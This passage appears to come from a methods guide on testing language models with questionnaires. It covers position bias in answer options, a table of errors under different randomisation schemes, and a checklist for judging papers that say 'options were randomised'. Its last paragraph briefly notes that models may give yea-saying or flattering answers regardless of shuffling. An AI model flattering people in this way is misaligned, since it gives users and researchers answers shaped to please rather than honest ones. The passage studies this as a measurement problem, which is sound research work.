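Lin recommends that researchers vary option order when they test reliability, and that they save every prompt as sent and every unparsed reply. Kishore adds that reports should include all the wordings and explain how the researchers established that these were equivalent. Neither specifically asks for the option order on each trial, so testers should add a column for it to the data.

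Papers often omit even basic details. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) reviewed papers in another field and found that only 16.43% gave the exact model version, although about three quarters described their prompts at least in part.

### Reading "options were randomised"

Many papers describe their control for position bias in a single sentence, such as "options were randomised", which could mean several things. The table gives the typical error that the random choice of orders leaves in the trait score. It assumes a model that picks the first option 40% of the time regardless of the item, and a trait with eight forward-keyed items.

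| What the researchers may have done | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Drawn one random order and used it for the whole study | 0.57 |
| Drawn one random order for each item | 0.20 |
| Drawn a new order for each of ten calls per item | 0.06 |

The first procedure is no better than a fixed order, because every item has the same bias. In all three procedures, the bias also pulls the score towards the midpoint, and more randomisation doesn't prevent that.

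A reader should also look for answers to these questions:

- Did the researchers shuffle the answer options or the questionnaire's items?
- Did they scramble the scale, rotate it or only reverse it?
- Did the letters or numbers stay in place, or move with the labels? If 5 always means "Agree strongly", shuffling leaves a preference for the number 5 untouched.
- Did the program score the label the model chose, or the position?
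- Did all the models see the same orders?
- How much did the answers differ between orders?

If the paper answers none of these questions but provides raw data with the order of each trial, the reader can still run the checks above. Final scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the randomisation worked.

On its own, the sentence supports only the claim that the researchers did not deliberately use one fixed order. If they drew a new order for every call, it also supports the claim that a preference for one position probably didn't push the average towards either end of the scale. It doesn't show that the model's answers are stable across orders, because that requires the results for each order. It also doesn't rule out yea-saying or flattering answers, which can persist however often the options are shuffled.
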